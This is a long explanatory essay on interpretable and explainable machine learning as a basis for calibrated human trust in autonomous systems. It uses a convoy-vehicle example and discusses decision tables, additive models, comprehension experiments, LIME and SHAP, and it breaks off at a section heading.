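# Interpretable, comprehensible and explainable machine learning as grounds for users' trust in autonomous systems

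## What does a user need in order to trust an autonomous system for good reason?

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a robot, self-driving car or software agent, that pursues a delegated goal and chooses at least some of its own actions. The person who delegates the goal must still decide which tasks to hand over, whether to accept the system's plan and when to take back control.

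People can rely on automation too much or too little, and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Users can seldom learn everything about a machine before deciding whether to rely on it. In Lee and See's account, trust guides what people do when complexity and unforeseen situations prevent complete understanding.

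Several research fields offer users grounds for that trust. Machine learning, which builds programs by fitting them to data, has produced methods under names such as "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "explainable". Robotics and research on online shopping have produced others. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, argues that the machine learning methods all aim to let a user trust a system to operate in a certain way and therefore behave appropriately towards it. Israelsen and Ahmed expanded this survey in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (2019), which supplies much of the vocabulary below. Sharing this aim doesn't show that the methods achieve it, and most of their designers gathered no data from users.

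### A convoy and its supervisor

Israelsen and Ahmed use one example throughout their survey. An unmanned ground vehicle must protect an important passenger while leading a small convoy through a road network. A hostile pursuer is somewhere in the same network. Ground sensors cover only parts of the network and sometimes raise false alarms, so nobody knows exactly where the pursuer is. The vehicle can go straight on, turn left or right, turn back or stay put. A human supervisor monitors the vehicle without knowing its software in detail. The supervisor can question its actions, set it to a more aggressive or more conservative stance, and pass on information about the pursuer.

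The software could use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical model of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. It merges the sensor reports into a probability for each place the pursuer might be, and applies a policy, a rule that selects the next move given those probabilities. Designers compute the policy to maximise, on average, a utility function, a score that rewards a quick exit and penalises capture. In practice the computation is approximate, so the policy may not be the best one.

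Some routes let the vehicle locate the pursuer before heading for the exit, but they take much longer. Faster routes are less safe because they leave the pursuer's position uncertain. A long detour may therefore be a sound way to gather information, or it may be a mistake. Both cases look alike on a video feed, yet the supervisor has to decide whether to let the vehicle continue.

### The trust cycle

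Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system and accept exposure to its failures, given what the user believes about it. For the supervisor, this means being willing to rely on the vehicle's planning and sensing while a passenger's safety is at stake. Reliance is the action the supervisor then takes, such as approving or rejecting a route, or correcting the estimate of the pursuer's position. An assurance is any property or behaviour of the system that raises or lowers trust, whether or not anyone designed it to.

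Israelsen and Ahmed describe a cycle linking assurances, trust and behaviour. Suppose the vehicle displays a 70 per cent chance of escape by its chosen route. That assurance changes the supervisor's trust, the supervisor approves the route, and the vehicle drives it. The outcome the supervisor sees is a new assurance, good or bad, which influences the decision at the next junction. Israelsen adds that an assurance affects behaviour only through trust and can never force it, so the supervisor remains free to overrule the vehicle.

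The cycle can correct a mistaken level of trust only while the user keeps seeing results. A supervisor who loses confidence early and then always steers by hand never learns whether the planner would have done well. One who approves everything does learn how well the planner performs, but may lose the convoy in the process. Earlier experience also affects how users interpret new evidence. In an experiment by Freedy and colleagues that Israelsen describes, people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles of low, medium or high ability. They were more likely to use the medium-ability vehicle if they had started with the high-ability one than if they had started with the low-ability one.

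Many assurances are unintentional. A vehicle with rust holes and loose panels may lose the supervisor's trust even if its planner is excellent, and a user cannot tell which features the designer meant as evidence. Omissions can also act as assurances. Israelsen points out that when a system reports no uncertainty, a user may conclude that it is perfectly confident.

People delegate tasks to avoid thinking about them, which is an obvious objection to showing users more of a system's workings. Israelsen and Ahmed answer it with a view of autonomy from the researcher Miller, in which the user is like someone supervising a subordinate. The supervisor needs to know whether the subordinate can do the job within the goals and constraints the supervisor has set, and much less about how. This narrows what the user needs to know, but in unfamiliar situations, where a system has no track record on the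 task, knowing how it reaches decisions may be the best available guide to whether it will succeed.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for errors in using automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) review of research on how people use it. Misuse is overreliance, as by the crew of the Royal Majesty, and can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as in the paper mills. For single outputs, the corresponding errors are overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one.

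"Abuse" has two meanings in this literature. Parasuraman and Riley use it for designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain. They warn that such abuse promotes misuse and disuse among operators. Israelsen and Ahmed use the word for deploying a system in the wrong context, and Israelsen's earlier example is flying a quadcopter underwater. Assurances cannot always remedy abuse in the older sense. If a manager gives one supervisor twelve convoys to watch at once, a better display on each vehicle will not enable the supervisor to pay enough attention to them all.

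Misuse and disuse are things people do, and people's reports of their own trust turn out to be a poor guide to them. Israelsen collects three experiments on the point:

- Dzindolet and colleagues gave people feedback on a system's performance. Stated trust rose, but people's reliance on the system did not reflect it.
- Wickens and colleagues had pilots fly with partly unreliable data and highlighting. The reliability of these aids affected the outcome of the task and had no measurable effect on the pilots' stated trust.
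- Salem and colleagues had people watch a household robot, sometimes a faulty one. Faults lowered stated trust, yet did not seem to change whether people would cooperate with the robot on other tasks. Israelsen's guess is that participants assumed its designers must have known what they were doing.

Israelsen and Ahmed want designers to calibrate what users do rather than what they say they feel. That seems right, although behaviour alone can also mislead. A supervisor who approves every route will seem to have good judgement as long as the vehicle performs well. Their trust is justified only if it rests on evidence of how the vehicle behaves, and the difference between justified and unjustified trust shows when the vehicle starts to fail.

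### Hard assurances for certifiers, soft ones for users

Engineers who specialise in validation and verification, the formal checking of systems against their specifications, use "assurance" in a stricter sense, to mean structured evidence that a system does or does not function according to a specification fixed in advance. Israelsen and Ahmed call these hard assurances. A certifier might want a proof that the convoy vehicle's controller never commands a speed above some limit. Such a proof is valuable, but it gives the supervisor little help in deciding whether to approve a left turn in the next ten seconds. Soft assurances are those that designers intend to affect users' trust and behaviour.

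Hard assurances are also difficult to obtain for these systems. The project page for the University of Colorado Boulder's *User-Adaptive Assurances for Enhancing Trust*, on which Ahmed is an investigator, lists non-deterministic behavior and perception in complex environments among the barriers to certification. Users have to judge for themselves whatever certification does not cover.

A single method can provide both formal guarantees and messages meant for the user. Israelsen and Ahmed cite one by Raman and colleagues, in which a non-expert gives a robot its task in structured everyday language. If the instructions are consistent and achievable, software builds a controller that provably carries them out. If not, it shows the user which instructions conflict or cannot be met. The method does not address how this message affects the user's trust or behaviour.

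### What trust is made of

The designer of a soft assurance has to know which part of trust it is meant to change. *What is Trust?* (McKnight and Chervany, 2000) collects definitions of trust from sixty-five articles and books in psychology, the social sciences, and management and communications, and derives a four-part model from them.

Disposition to trust is a general tendency to depend on others. McKnight and Chervany mention an employee who trusted a new manager she had never met because she trusted all new people until they gave her a reason not to. Institution-based trust is the belief that surrounding conditions favour success. These conditions include safeguards such as contracts, regulations and legal recourse, as well as "situational normality", the sense that things are in their proper order. In an example they take from the sociologist Garfinkel, a man mentioned that he had had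 a flat tyre, and the experimenter asked what he meant. The man became hostile, and trust broke down because the exchange no longer made sense. Trusting beliefs concern the other party's competence, benevolence, integrity and predictability. Trusting intentions are a person's willingness to depend on that party and their estimate of how likely they are to do so. *What Trust Means in E-Commerce Customer Relationships* (2001), by the same researchers, relates the scheme to online shoppers.

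The model describes trust between people and may not carry over to machines. On this question, Israelsen relies on Tripp and colleagues, who asked people about Microsoft Access, a recommendation assistant and Facebook. Human-style trust fitted Facebook better, and system-style trust fitted Access better. Israelsen treats the difference as negligible in practice because "functionality", the term that replaces "competence" for simple software, means nearly the same thing.

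Of the factors in the model, Israelsen and Ahmed target only competence, predictability and situational normality. They don't argue for this choice, but the likeliest reason is that a system can inform a user about these three while it works. Disposition forms over years, starting in childhood, and regulations lie outside the vehicle. The three are also worth distinguishing. In Muir and Moray's experiment with a simulated pasteurising plant, operators learned to trust an unreliable system so long as it was consistent, presumably because they could work around faults they could foresee. The experiment had only six participants, so the result is weak. A vehicle that is competent and predictable on familiar roads may still face a road network unlike any it has encountered before, so the user also needs to know whether the situation is normal.

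Focusing on competence and predictability leaves out benevolence and integrity. McKnight and Chervany counted 98 references to particular characteristics in their definitions of trust, of which 64 concerned benevolence or integrity and 26 concerned competence or predictability. Israelsen and Ahmed partly address this by treating a system that shares the user's goals as more predictable. That may be enough for a military vehicle whose owner and user are on the same side, but it is less convincing for an online shop, where the seller profits from the buyer's choice.

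### Interpretable, comprehensible, explainable

Authors define "interpretable," "comprehensible" and "explainable" differently, and some use them as synonyms. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as interchangeable. Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish between the terms, and the distinction is worth keeping.

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read. A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, given afterward by a separate procedure or by the model in its own words. Suppose the convoy vehicle turns left. If it runs on a short decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a decision, the supervisor can trace the exact conditions that led to the turn. If it runs on a large neural network with an explanation program attached, the screen may display "turned left because a sensor detected movement ahead". That explanation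 could be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the turn, or it could be a plausible story about a turn that had some other cause. The supervisor cannot tell which by reading it.

A model is comprehensible if tests show that people can understand and use it. A readable model may not meet this standard. For example, a person can read every branch of a decision tree with four hundred branches, but no supervisor could work through it at a road junction. Israelsen similarly describes interpretability as a continuum that depends on the complexity of the problem, the user's expertise and the time available, which can range from a few seconds to months of study.

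Israelsen's view of which approach deserves more effort seems to have shifted. In the 2017 version, Israelsen favours generating explanations for opaque models, arguing that engineers cannot keep designing a new readable model for every problem. Two years later, Israelsen and Ahmed recommend a balance between the two approaches. They note that readable models do not always perform worse than opaque ones, and that their main drawback is the work needed to design them.

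### Seven kinds of assurance

Israelsen and Ahmed arrange designed assurances by how far the system's core function depends on them. From the most built-in to the least, their classes are:

1. value alignment
2. interpretable models and processes
3. human-like behaviour
4. user interaction
5. self-assessment
6. information visualisation
7. user assessment, in which users judge from their own observation

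Value alignment has a compact formal statement. Let U_A(a, s) be the score the vehicle assigns to action a in situation s, and U_H(a, s) the score the supervisor would assign. In the ideal case the same action is best by both scores in every situation:

arg max U_A(a, s) = arg max U_H(a, s), taken over all actions a.

The supervisor sees the driving but neither utility function. In the convoy example, the new vehicle has learned its policy by a form of trial and error that avoids dangerous trials, and a supervisor who knows the older models notices that it handles risky situations more carefully. This is evidence of competence, but it is limited because, as the formula shows, a vehicle with the wrong utility function looks aligned until it meets a situation in which the two functions favour different actions.

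With an interpretable model, the supervisor opens the vehicle's decision tree after an unexpected turn, finds the conditions behind it, and learns that the vehicle was not equipped for the move the supervisor would have preferred. With human-like behaviour, the vehicle starts towards road A, stops, and takes road B, and the supervisor infers that some limitation ruled out A. Resemblance to people does not always increase trust, however. In a coin-entrusting game run by Wu and colleagues, participants risked more coins with an opponent presented as a computer than with one presented as human, although both were programs. With user interaction, the vehicle asks the supervisor for news of the pursuer and combines the answers with its sensor data, so the supervisor learns the vehicle's limits by working with it.

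The remaining classes add information without changing how the vehicle drives. For self-assessment, the software compares the new road network with earlier ones before departure and reports high confidence in its solver, the routine that computes the policy. This confidence figure is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten missions rated at 90 per cent succeed. A visualisation might show how sensor uncertainty in the current weather could affect the mission. User assessment can be as simple as reading a speedometer. If it shows a high speed while the vehicle is not moving, a supervisor who remembers the training will conclude that the vehicle is stuck and send help, but an untrained supervisor might not know what the reading means.

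This ordering mainly helps engineers, who must plan for a built-in assurance from the start but can add a speedometer late. Israelsen and Ahmed also expect built-in assurances to affect users more strongly, but that does not make them better evidence. The supervisor may learn more about the vehicle's actual state from a working speedometer than from careful driving that comes from a badly specified utility function.

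All seven convoy stories end well because they are illustrations, not experiments. In each one, the assurance is true and the supervisor reads it correctly. Either condition can fail without the other. The solver's confidence may rest on a poor measure of how similar two road networks are, so that a sensible supervisor approves a bad plan, or the decision tree may be exactly right while the supervisor follows the wrong branch. Any assurance therefore has to pass two tests. The evidence has to track the system's actual behavior, so that it gets worse when the system is about to fail, and the user has to follow the system when it is right and stop when it is wrong.

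## Can people understand models that are simple enough to read?

A readable model almost automatically meets one of the two requirements for an assurance. The supervisor reads the same model that determines the vehicle's turns, so the evidence cannot diverge from the vehicle's behaviour, as a separately produced explanation can. Few researchers have tested whether reading the model helps human supervisors make better decisions.

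### One policy written four ways

Suppose the convoy vehicle chooses each move by three yes-or-no questions. Have sensors detected the pursuer in the last minute? Is the exit within a kilometre? Do sensors cover the next road? In a decision tree, three questions with two answers each give at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and each path is a rule. A decision table sets out the same rules as rows:

| Recent detection | Exit within 1 km | Next road covered | Move |
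| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | go straight on |
| yes | yes | no | go straight on |
| yes | no | yes | take the detour |
| yes | no | no | stay put |
| no | yes | yes | go straight on |
| no | yes | no | go straight on |
| no | no | yes | go straight on |
| no | no | no | take the detour |

A rule list is shorter. The reader works down it and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. If the exit is within a kilometre, go straight on.
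2. Otherwise, if there is a recent detection and the next road is uncovered, stay put.
3. Otherwise, if either of those is true, take the detour.
4. Otherwise, go straight on.

A scoring card does the same job by adding up points. A recent detection adds one point, an uncovered road adds one, and a nearby exit subtracts two. If the total is zero or below, the vehicle goes straight on; at one it takes the detour, and at two it stays put.

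The four versions produce identical moves, but some are easier to use than others. The card is the easiest to memorise. The list is compact, but someone who reads rule 3 alone will wrongly expect a detour after a detection near the exit. The table makes it easy to spot the second row, where the vehicle drives onto an unwatched road just after a detection because the exit is close. A supervisor who finds that too bold can object before departure.

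*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) distinguishes between models that a person can simulate, by working through them from inputs to output, and modular models, which a person can read one part at a time. All four versions of the convoy policy are simple enough to simulate. Larger readable models are usually only modular.

### Additive models and the asthma patients

A generalised additive model, or GAM, is like a scoring card with curves in place of fixed points. A patient's age, for instance, contributes whatever amount the age curve shows at that age. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use an extended version called GA2M, which adds terms for pairs of features:

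g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is its probability p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, each f_j is a curve for one feature, and each f_ij is a surface for two features, which designers can draw as a heat map. To get a prediction, a person adds the baseline to the values from the curves and surfaces, then converts the total back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). A total of about −2.2 gives a risk of 10 per cent. A feature that adds one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and raises that risk to about 23 per cent. Each curve or surface averages zero across the training patients, so an expert can delete one without shifting the average prediction.

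The hospital case that made these models well known began in the mid-1990s. A large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

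Another program in the project learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural network, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. It might have picked up a similar pattern about pregnant women. They chose the less accurate logistic regression instead, because they could read and change every weight in it.

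Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M with 46 single-feature terms and ten pairwise terms to data on 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma term again lowered predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, effects the original researchers had not noticed. According to the abstract of a later talk on the work, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Reading one model therefore does not reveal everything a different model has learned from the same data.

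An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, which is to add a feature closely correlated with asthma and retrain the model. If the added feature recorded how intensively each patient was treated, asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk in the new model.

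Ordinary accuracy testing would not have caught the problem. The asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model scored well by predicting that they would survive. Caruana (2022) argues in lecture slides that the model is good for a health insurer as it stands but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. If a model is readable, someone who knows how it will be used can check whether it suits that use.

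A reader may need considerable knowledge to spot a model's errors. Most people would question the asthma term, but the curve for heart rate is harder to judge. It is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contain no patients in that range. Apparently, whoever recorded the data entered normal heart rates as zero. A reader needs to know which heart rates are normal and how the hospital recorded them to see why the curve looks wrong.

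Size is another obstacle. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a model with 4,456 terms built from 3,956 features. They don't expect anyone to read it all, so they rank the terms for each patient by how much they raise the predicted risk. Usually fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted risk, the top terms were counts of recent hospital stays, such as 19 in the past year. This is a sensible way to explain a high score, but it's less useful for finding errors like the asthma one, because the examples list only the six terms that raise each patient's risk most, and a term that wrongly lowers risk would be near the bottom of the ranking.

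### Comprehension as a test score

So far, "readable" has been a judgement about the model. In 1988 Donald Michie, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, proposed criteria for machine learning that also involve the people who use the results. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe three levels:

- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
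- **Strong:** the system also gives what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the system also teaches those rules to people, who then perform better than if they had only studied the training data.

Muggleton and colleagues measure comprehensibility with a test modelled on reading tests for schoolchildren. They define a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as how accurately, on average, those people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again.

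To test the ultra-strong criterion, they invented a chemistry problem whose hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent". They asked 22 students to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions. After seeing the rules that a learning program called Metagol had found, they averaged 5.24. Practice might explain some of the gain, but a separate group of 21 students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, far above 1.76.

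The experiment is good evidence that people can use a machine-learned rule they could not have found themselves. However, the students had a background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language of the rules, which gave them an advantage. The learned rules were also correct, so the experiment tested whether people can apply a good rule, which is easier than noticing a bad one.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that short rules are not always easy to understand. In it, 78 students received definitions of family relations with meaningless labels. Only 32 recognised the definition of "ancestor", which is short but refers to itself, while 54 recognised the much longer definition of "great-grandparent". Students who recognised "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly.

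A model's format also affects how well people understand it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had people classify cases, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and judge whether two models were equivalent. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules, and they preferred tables. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) note that these participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats. Experienced tree users might do better with trees.

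Muggleton and colleagues also describe a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues that compared rule lists with decision sets, in which each rule can be read without tracking which earlier ones failed. People answered questions about the decision sets faster and more accurately, and their written descriptions of the classes a model defined were three times as accurate with decision sets as with rule lists. The result fits the trouble with rule 3 of the convoy list, whose meaning depends on the rules above it.

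Piltaver and colleagues tested trees in more detail, with 98 questions and 69 respondents. The most important factor was how far down the tree a person had to read to answer. Deeper questions took longer and felt harder, although accuracy on simple classification did not fall. Data-mining experts classified 99 per cent of cases correctly, with a median time of 13 seconds. The gap between experts and students widened when they had to discover something new about unusual cases, with experts getting 89 per cent right and students 64 per cent.

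These figures give a rough estimate of how long a supervisor would take to read the convoy vehicle's tree as it grows. At 13 seconds per rule, the eight rules of the three-question tree would take under two minutes. The supervisor could then predict the vehicle's move in any situation the tree covers, and say which change in the facts would alter it. A tree ten questions deep has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, which would take about 3 hours and 42 minutes at the same speed. The real time would probably be longer, since the trees in the study had no more than 11 end points.

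Given time, the supervisor could still trace a single turn through the deep tree by answering ten questions, but could not foresee the vehicle's behaviour as a whole. For example, the supervisor can see at a glance from the small tree whether the vehicle ever enters an unwatched road after a detection, but in the deep tree the answer may be spread over hundreds of branches. A computer can check all 1,024 rules almost instantly, so the deep tree remains useful to an engineer who knows which question to ask.

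### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A supervisor who can predict the vehicle's next move must still recognise when that move is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments that tested these abilities separately with 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a model that used two features and others one that used eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The apartments and the rounded predictions were almost always the same for everyone, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation. The simplest visible model was:

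price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model's weakness is easy to find on paper. It values a 726-square-foot one-bedroom apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom and $1,516,000 with three, because it doesn't account for how unusual three bathrooms are in a one-bedroom home. The researchers put an apartment like this at the end of the test to see which participants would correct the price.

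In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's weights were clearly the best at predicting its output. Compared with people given the hidden eight-feature model, they reported slightly more confidence in their model (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale) but followed it no more closely, so their stated trust again did not match their behavior. Following it more closely would have helped them, because its estimates for ordinary apartments were better than theirs.

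Seeing the weights made people's price estimates for the three-bathroom apartment worse, because they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only predictions (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In both experiments, people's estimates for ordinary apartments were least accurate when they saw the eight-feature model with its weights, the version that gave them the most information.

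The other two experiments looked into why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning. With the warning, people corrected the price more overall, and seeing the weights made no significant difference. The researchers attribute these results to information overload, because people occupied with the weights may overlook how unusual the apartment is. The fourth experiment supports this explanation because it also removed a step in which people had guessed the model's output and might have become anchored to that number.

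These results come from members of the public who were paid a flat fee, so they had nothing to lose from a bad estimate. A doctor or a trained supervisor might do better. The experiments also tested only one kind of model in one domain, and the finding about mistakes depends on very few apartments, some of them invented. But the samples were large and the main results recurred, so designers can no longer assume that a clear model will help users catch its errors.

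Readable models did help people who were looking for faults and had time to think. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing the large value it put on bathrooms. The hospital researchers found the asthma problem in the same way. Users who face one case after another have less chance to do this, but these experiments suggest that asking them to make their own judgement first and warning them when a case is unusual are two easy ways to help.

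### Does readability cost accuracy?

If readable models mainly help inspectors, they are most valuable where undetected faults do serious harm. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should prefer readable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. One of her reasons is that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it.

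Rudin's other main reason is that opaque models are often little more accurate than readable ones. Where data consist of meaningful features, many different models may predict about equally well, and she thinks at least one of them is likely to be readable. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A short rule list based on age, sex and criminal history predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. Rudin adds that reading a model helps developers find errors in their data, so the readable model may be more accurate in the end.

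The opposing view is that accuracy and readability usually trade off. Caruana and colleagues begin from it, observing that logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than opaque models. Their own AUC results are closer to Rudin's position:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
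| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The last two are opaque because they combine many trees. The GA2M beat both on pneumonia and nearly matched LogitBoost on hospital returns. But the simplest readable model, logistic regression, came last on both tasks, and the GA2M for hospital returns had 4,456 terms. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as readable, since an additive model can perform as well as an opaque one and still be far too large for anyone to simulate.

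Researchers also disagree about whether people can understand the pairwise terms. Caruana and colleagues consider them intelligible because a heat map can display each one. *BAM* (2026) argues that many surfaces with complex shapes make a model hard to interpret intuitively, so it restricts each pairwise term to an ellipse, whose shape a person can read from a few numbers.

Recent work on tabular data also shows that readable models sometimes predict less accurately. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) compares models of asthma attacks among children in coastal Virginia. Sparse models, which keep only a few terms, predicted less well than neural networks, but they showed which exposures were worse in combination, such as sulphur dioxide with high temperatures. A readable model can also mislead by being too simple. Here, a plainer linear model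 made sulphur dioxide look protective. That effect disappeared in the sparse model, possibly because of those combinations.

Developers can't tell from either side's general claim how the two kinds of model will compare on a new dataset, but if the data is in tables, they can fit both and measure the difference. Rudin suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well. This rule seems reasonable where developers can make that comparison, but it does not specify how much accuracy is worth giving up when the readable model is slightly worse.

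Readable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. Rudin describes a more readable neural network that identifies birds by matching parts of a photograph to parts of training photographs. A user can see which patches the network matched, but not whether it matched them for colour, texture or shape. No short tree or scoring card performs nearly as well as a large neural network at recognising objects in a camera feed or following instructions in ordinary language.

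Control systems such as the convoy vehicle's often combine the two situations. The eight-rule table is fully readable, but "recent detection" may come from a neural network that processes camera images, or from software that merges unreliable sensor reports. The supervisor can then predict exactly what the vehicle will do if it registers a detection, but cannot tell from the table whether the pursuer is really there.

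## Do explanations of an opaque model show how it reached its output?

Suppose the convoy vehicle's camera network outputs a detection of the pursuer. The supervisor cannot read a network with millions of weights, but an engineer can attach a program that produces an explanation of each detection. The supervisor might use the explanation to find out what in the image led to this detection, or to predict how the network will respond to the next image. An explanation has to meet a much higher standard for the second use, and most methods were not designed for that use.

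### A simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one output at a time. It needs only the input and a way to run the opaque model on altered copies of it. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and records the network's output for each altered picture. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting pictures closer to the original more heavily. The user sees a few patches, each with its weight in the sum.

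Formally, the explanation of case x is the simple model g that minimises misfit plus complexity:

ξ(x) = arg min [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ], taken over all candidate models g

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the opaque model, z is an altered picture, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches remain in z. The weight π_x(z) shrinks as z becomes less like x. The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short, for instance by ruling out any sum with more than ten patches.

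A user may infer roughly how the output would change if the highlighted patches were removed from this picture. The inference applies only to this picture, and sometimes it fails even here. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a label that no choice of patches can explain. A weighted sum also fits badly if the model's output is highly nonlinear near the case being explained. The program can measure how badly the sum fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user that measurement.

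Nobody knows the true reasons behind an opaque model's output, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that people can read. They trained small decision trees and logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews, using at most ten words for each review. LIME identified more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered to the classifications. This is good evidence that LIME can find what small models base their outputs on, although a large network may be harder to approximate.

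LIME has also exposed serious faults in classifiers. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on posts held back from training, but LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent. In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

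LIME alters copies of the input at random, so a second run may give a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty, which a single list of weights does not show.

### Two vehicles with the same explanation

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the output for this case and a baseline output. The program needs the model, the case and some background data to stand in for missing features. It returns one number per feature, called a Shapley value:

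φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of features that excludes i

M is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in v from adding feature i to S. A Shapley value is therefore the average change a feature makes across every order in which the features could be added.

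Lundberg and Lee show that only this formula meets three conditions:

- The numbers add up to the difference being explained.
- Absent features get zero.
- A feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but none of them requires the numbers to predict what the model does in another case.

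Two hypothetical vehicles each have a left and a right sensor. Vehicle A brakes only if both sensors fire. Vehicle B brakes at half strength for each sensor that fires.

| Sensors firing | Vehicle A brakes at | Vehicle B brakes at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| left only | 0 | 0.5 |
| right only | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In each vehicle, both sensors fire and the vehicle stops. The baseline is that neither sensor fires. In vehicle A, whichever sensor is counted first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. In vehicle B, each sensor adds 0.5 in either order. Both screens therefore show the same explanation, with 0.5 for the left sensor and 0.5 for the right.

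If mud covers the right sensor and an obstacle appears, vehicle B slows down, while vehicle A drives on at full speed. The earlier explanation's arithmetic was correct for both vehicles, but the supervisor who took it to mean "each sensor produces half the braking" was right about B and dangerously wrong about A.

A LIME-style weighted sum gives the same weights. The best fit to vehicle A's four rows, counted equally, weights each sensor 0.5 and subtracts a constant 0.25. It is off by 0.25 on every row, whereas the sum for vehicle B fits perfectly. Displaying this error would therefore warn the supervisor that the weights describe A poorly.

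### What would have changed the output

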